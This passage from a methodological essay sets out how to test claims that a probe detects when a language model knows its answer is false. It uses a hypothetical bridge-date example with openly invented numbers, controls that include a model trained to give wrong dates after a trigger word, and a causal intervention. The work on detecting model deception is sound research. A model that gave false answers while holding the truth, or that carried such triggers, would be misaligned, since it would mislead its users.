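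7. Show that the model uses the information. This has no counterpart in the infant studies, because nobody can edit an infant's expectation and watch what happens. Infant researchers can't be blamed for leaving it out, but researchers with a model's weights can do it and should.

8. Claim no more than the test supports. Chou and King (2019), in *Infant Brain Detects Inconsistency Between Belief and Action*, tested 29 infants, had usable brain recordings from 18, found the effect in ten, and concluded that six-month-olds "already possess the ability". The requirement transfers unchanged. Cooney separates a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that picks up general misbehaviour could satisfy the first and be no use for the second.

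### Testing one claim

Suppose a language model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the right year is 1936. When asked to check its answer, the model confirms it. A probe classifies the answer as false, and a research team announces that the model knows it is false. All the numbers that follow are invented.

The team tested the probe on 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers from the same model. The table shows how many of each the probe marked as false, first as the team reported and then under stricter conditions. The last row is for a predictor trained on the same labelled examples as the probe, but using only the model's outputs, including its replies to a better-worded question.

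| Test | False answers marked false | True answers marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 layers | 850 | 100 |
| Layer and cut-off fixed in advance | 800 | 120 |
| New questions written by other people | 700 | 200 |
| Outputs only, same new questions | 620 | 200 |

The second and third rows make the probe less impressive but don't refute the claim. The fourth row changes the conclusion for most of the answers, because 560 of the 700 false answers that the probe catches can also be detected from the model's outputs. For those 560, the problem is how the team first asked the model to check itself, and better questions would fix it. The bridge answer is among the other 140.

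To rule out simpler causes, the team trains another predictor on the text of the questions and answers alone. The check of the model's outputs had missed 380 of the 1,000 false answers. The text predictor marks 180 of these as false, perhaps because they concern obscure subjects that the model often gets wrong. The probe detects 50 of the remaining 200, including the one about the bridge.

Next come the controls. For the positive control, the team trains a copy of the model to give wrong dates after a trigger word, using only dates that it otherwise gets right and can still use in indirect questions. For the negative control, it collects the model's wrong guesses about numbers drawn at random after its training ended. In both cases it again drops any answers that the outputs or the text give away. The probe marks 75% of the positive controls and 15% of the negative ones as false. If a share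 k of the 200 answers resemble the positive controls and the rest resemble the negative ones, then

0.75k + 0.15(1 − k) = 50 ÷ 200,

which makes k one-sixth. About 33 of the 200 are then errors that the model has the information to correct, and the probe catches 25 of those. It also catches 25 of the other 167. The bridge could belong to either group, so the chance that the model has the right information about it is only 50%.

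The result depends on how realistic the positive controls are. If the probe catches only 45% of such errors when they arise naturally, k is one-third and the chance for the bridge rises to 60%. Either way, the team's announcement was far too confident.

The team then looks for a different kind of evidence by asking the model how old the bridge was in 1950. The model answers 14, which fits 1936, rather than 18, which fits 1932. Suppose it gives the right age for 60% of the errors it has the information to correct and for 5% of the others. If this measure and the probe make their mistakes independently, the odds that the model has the information rise from even to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

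This reverses the verdict, but it supports a different claim. The model very probably has the right date and gives it in answer to an ordinary question, so the date is not hidden from the outputs. Having the right date also doesn't mean the model knows that 1932 is wrong, because it would have to compare the two dates to know that.

An intervention can test for such a comparison. If the model doesn't use 1932 when asked about age because it has registered that date as false, then changing the hidden state so that the probe classifies the date as true should make the model answer 18. The team tries this on 100 similar answers. The age changes to fit the wrong date in 6 of them, compared with 5 when the team changes the hidden state in a random direction. The model may register the error in some other part of its hidden state, but this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

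The team can now say that the model outputs the wrong year when asked directly but very probably has the right one stored. It can also say that the probe detects something that accompanies some errors of this kind. If the age had changed in 60 of the 100 cases, the team would have had good evidence for its original claim about the bridge.
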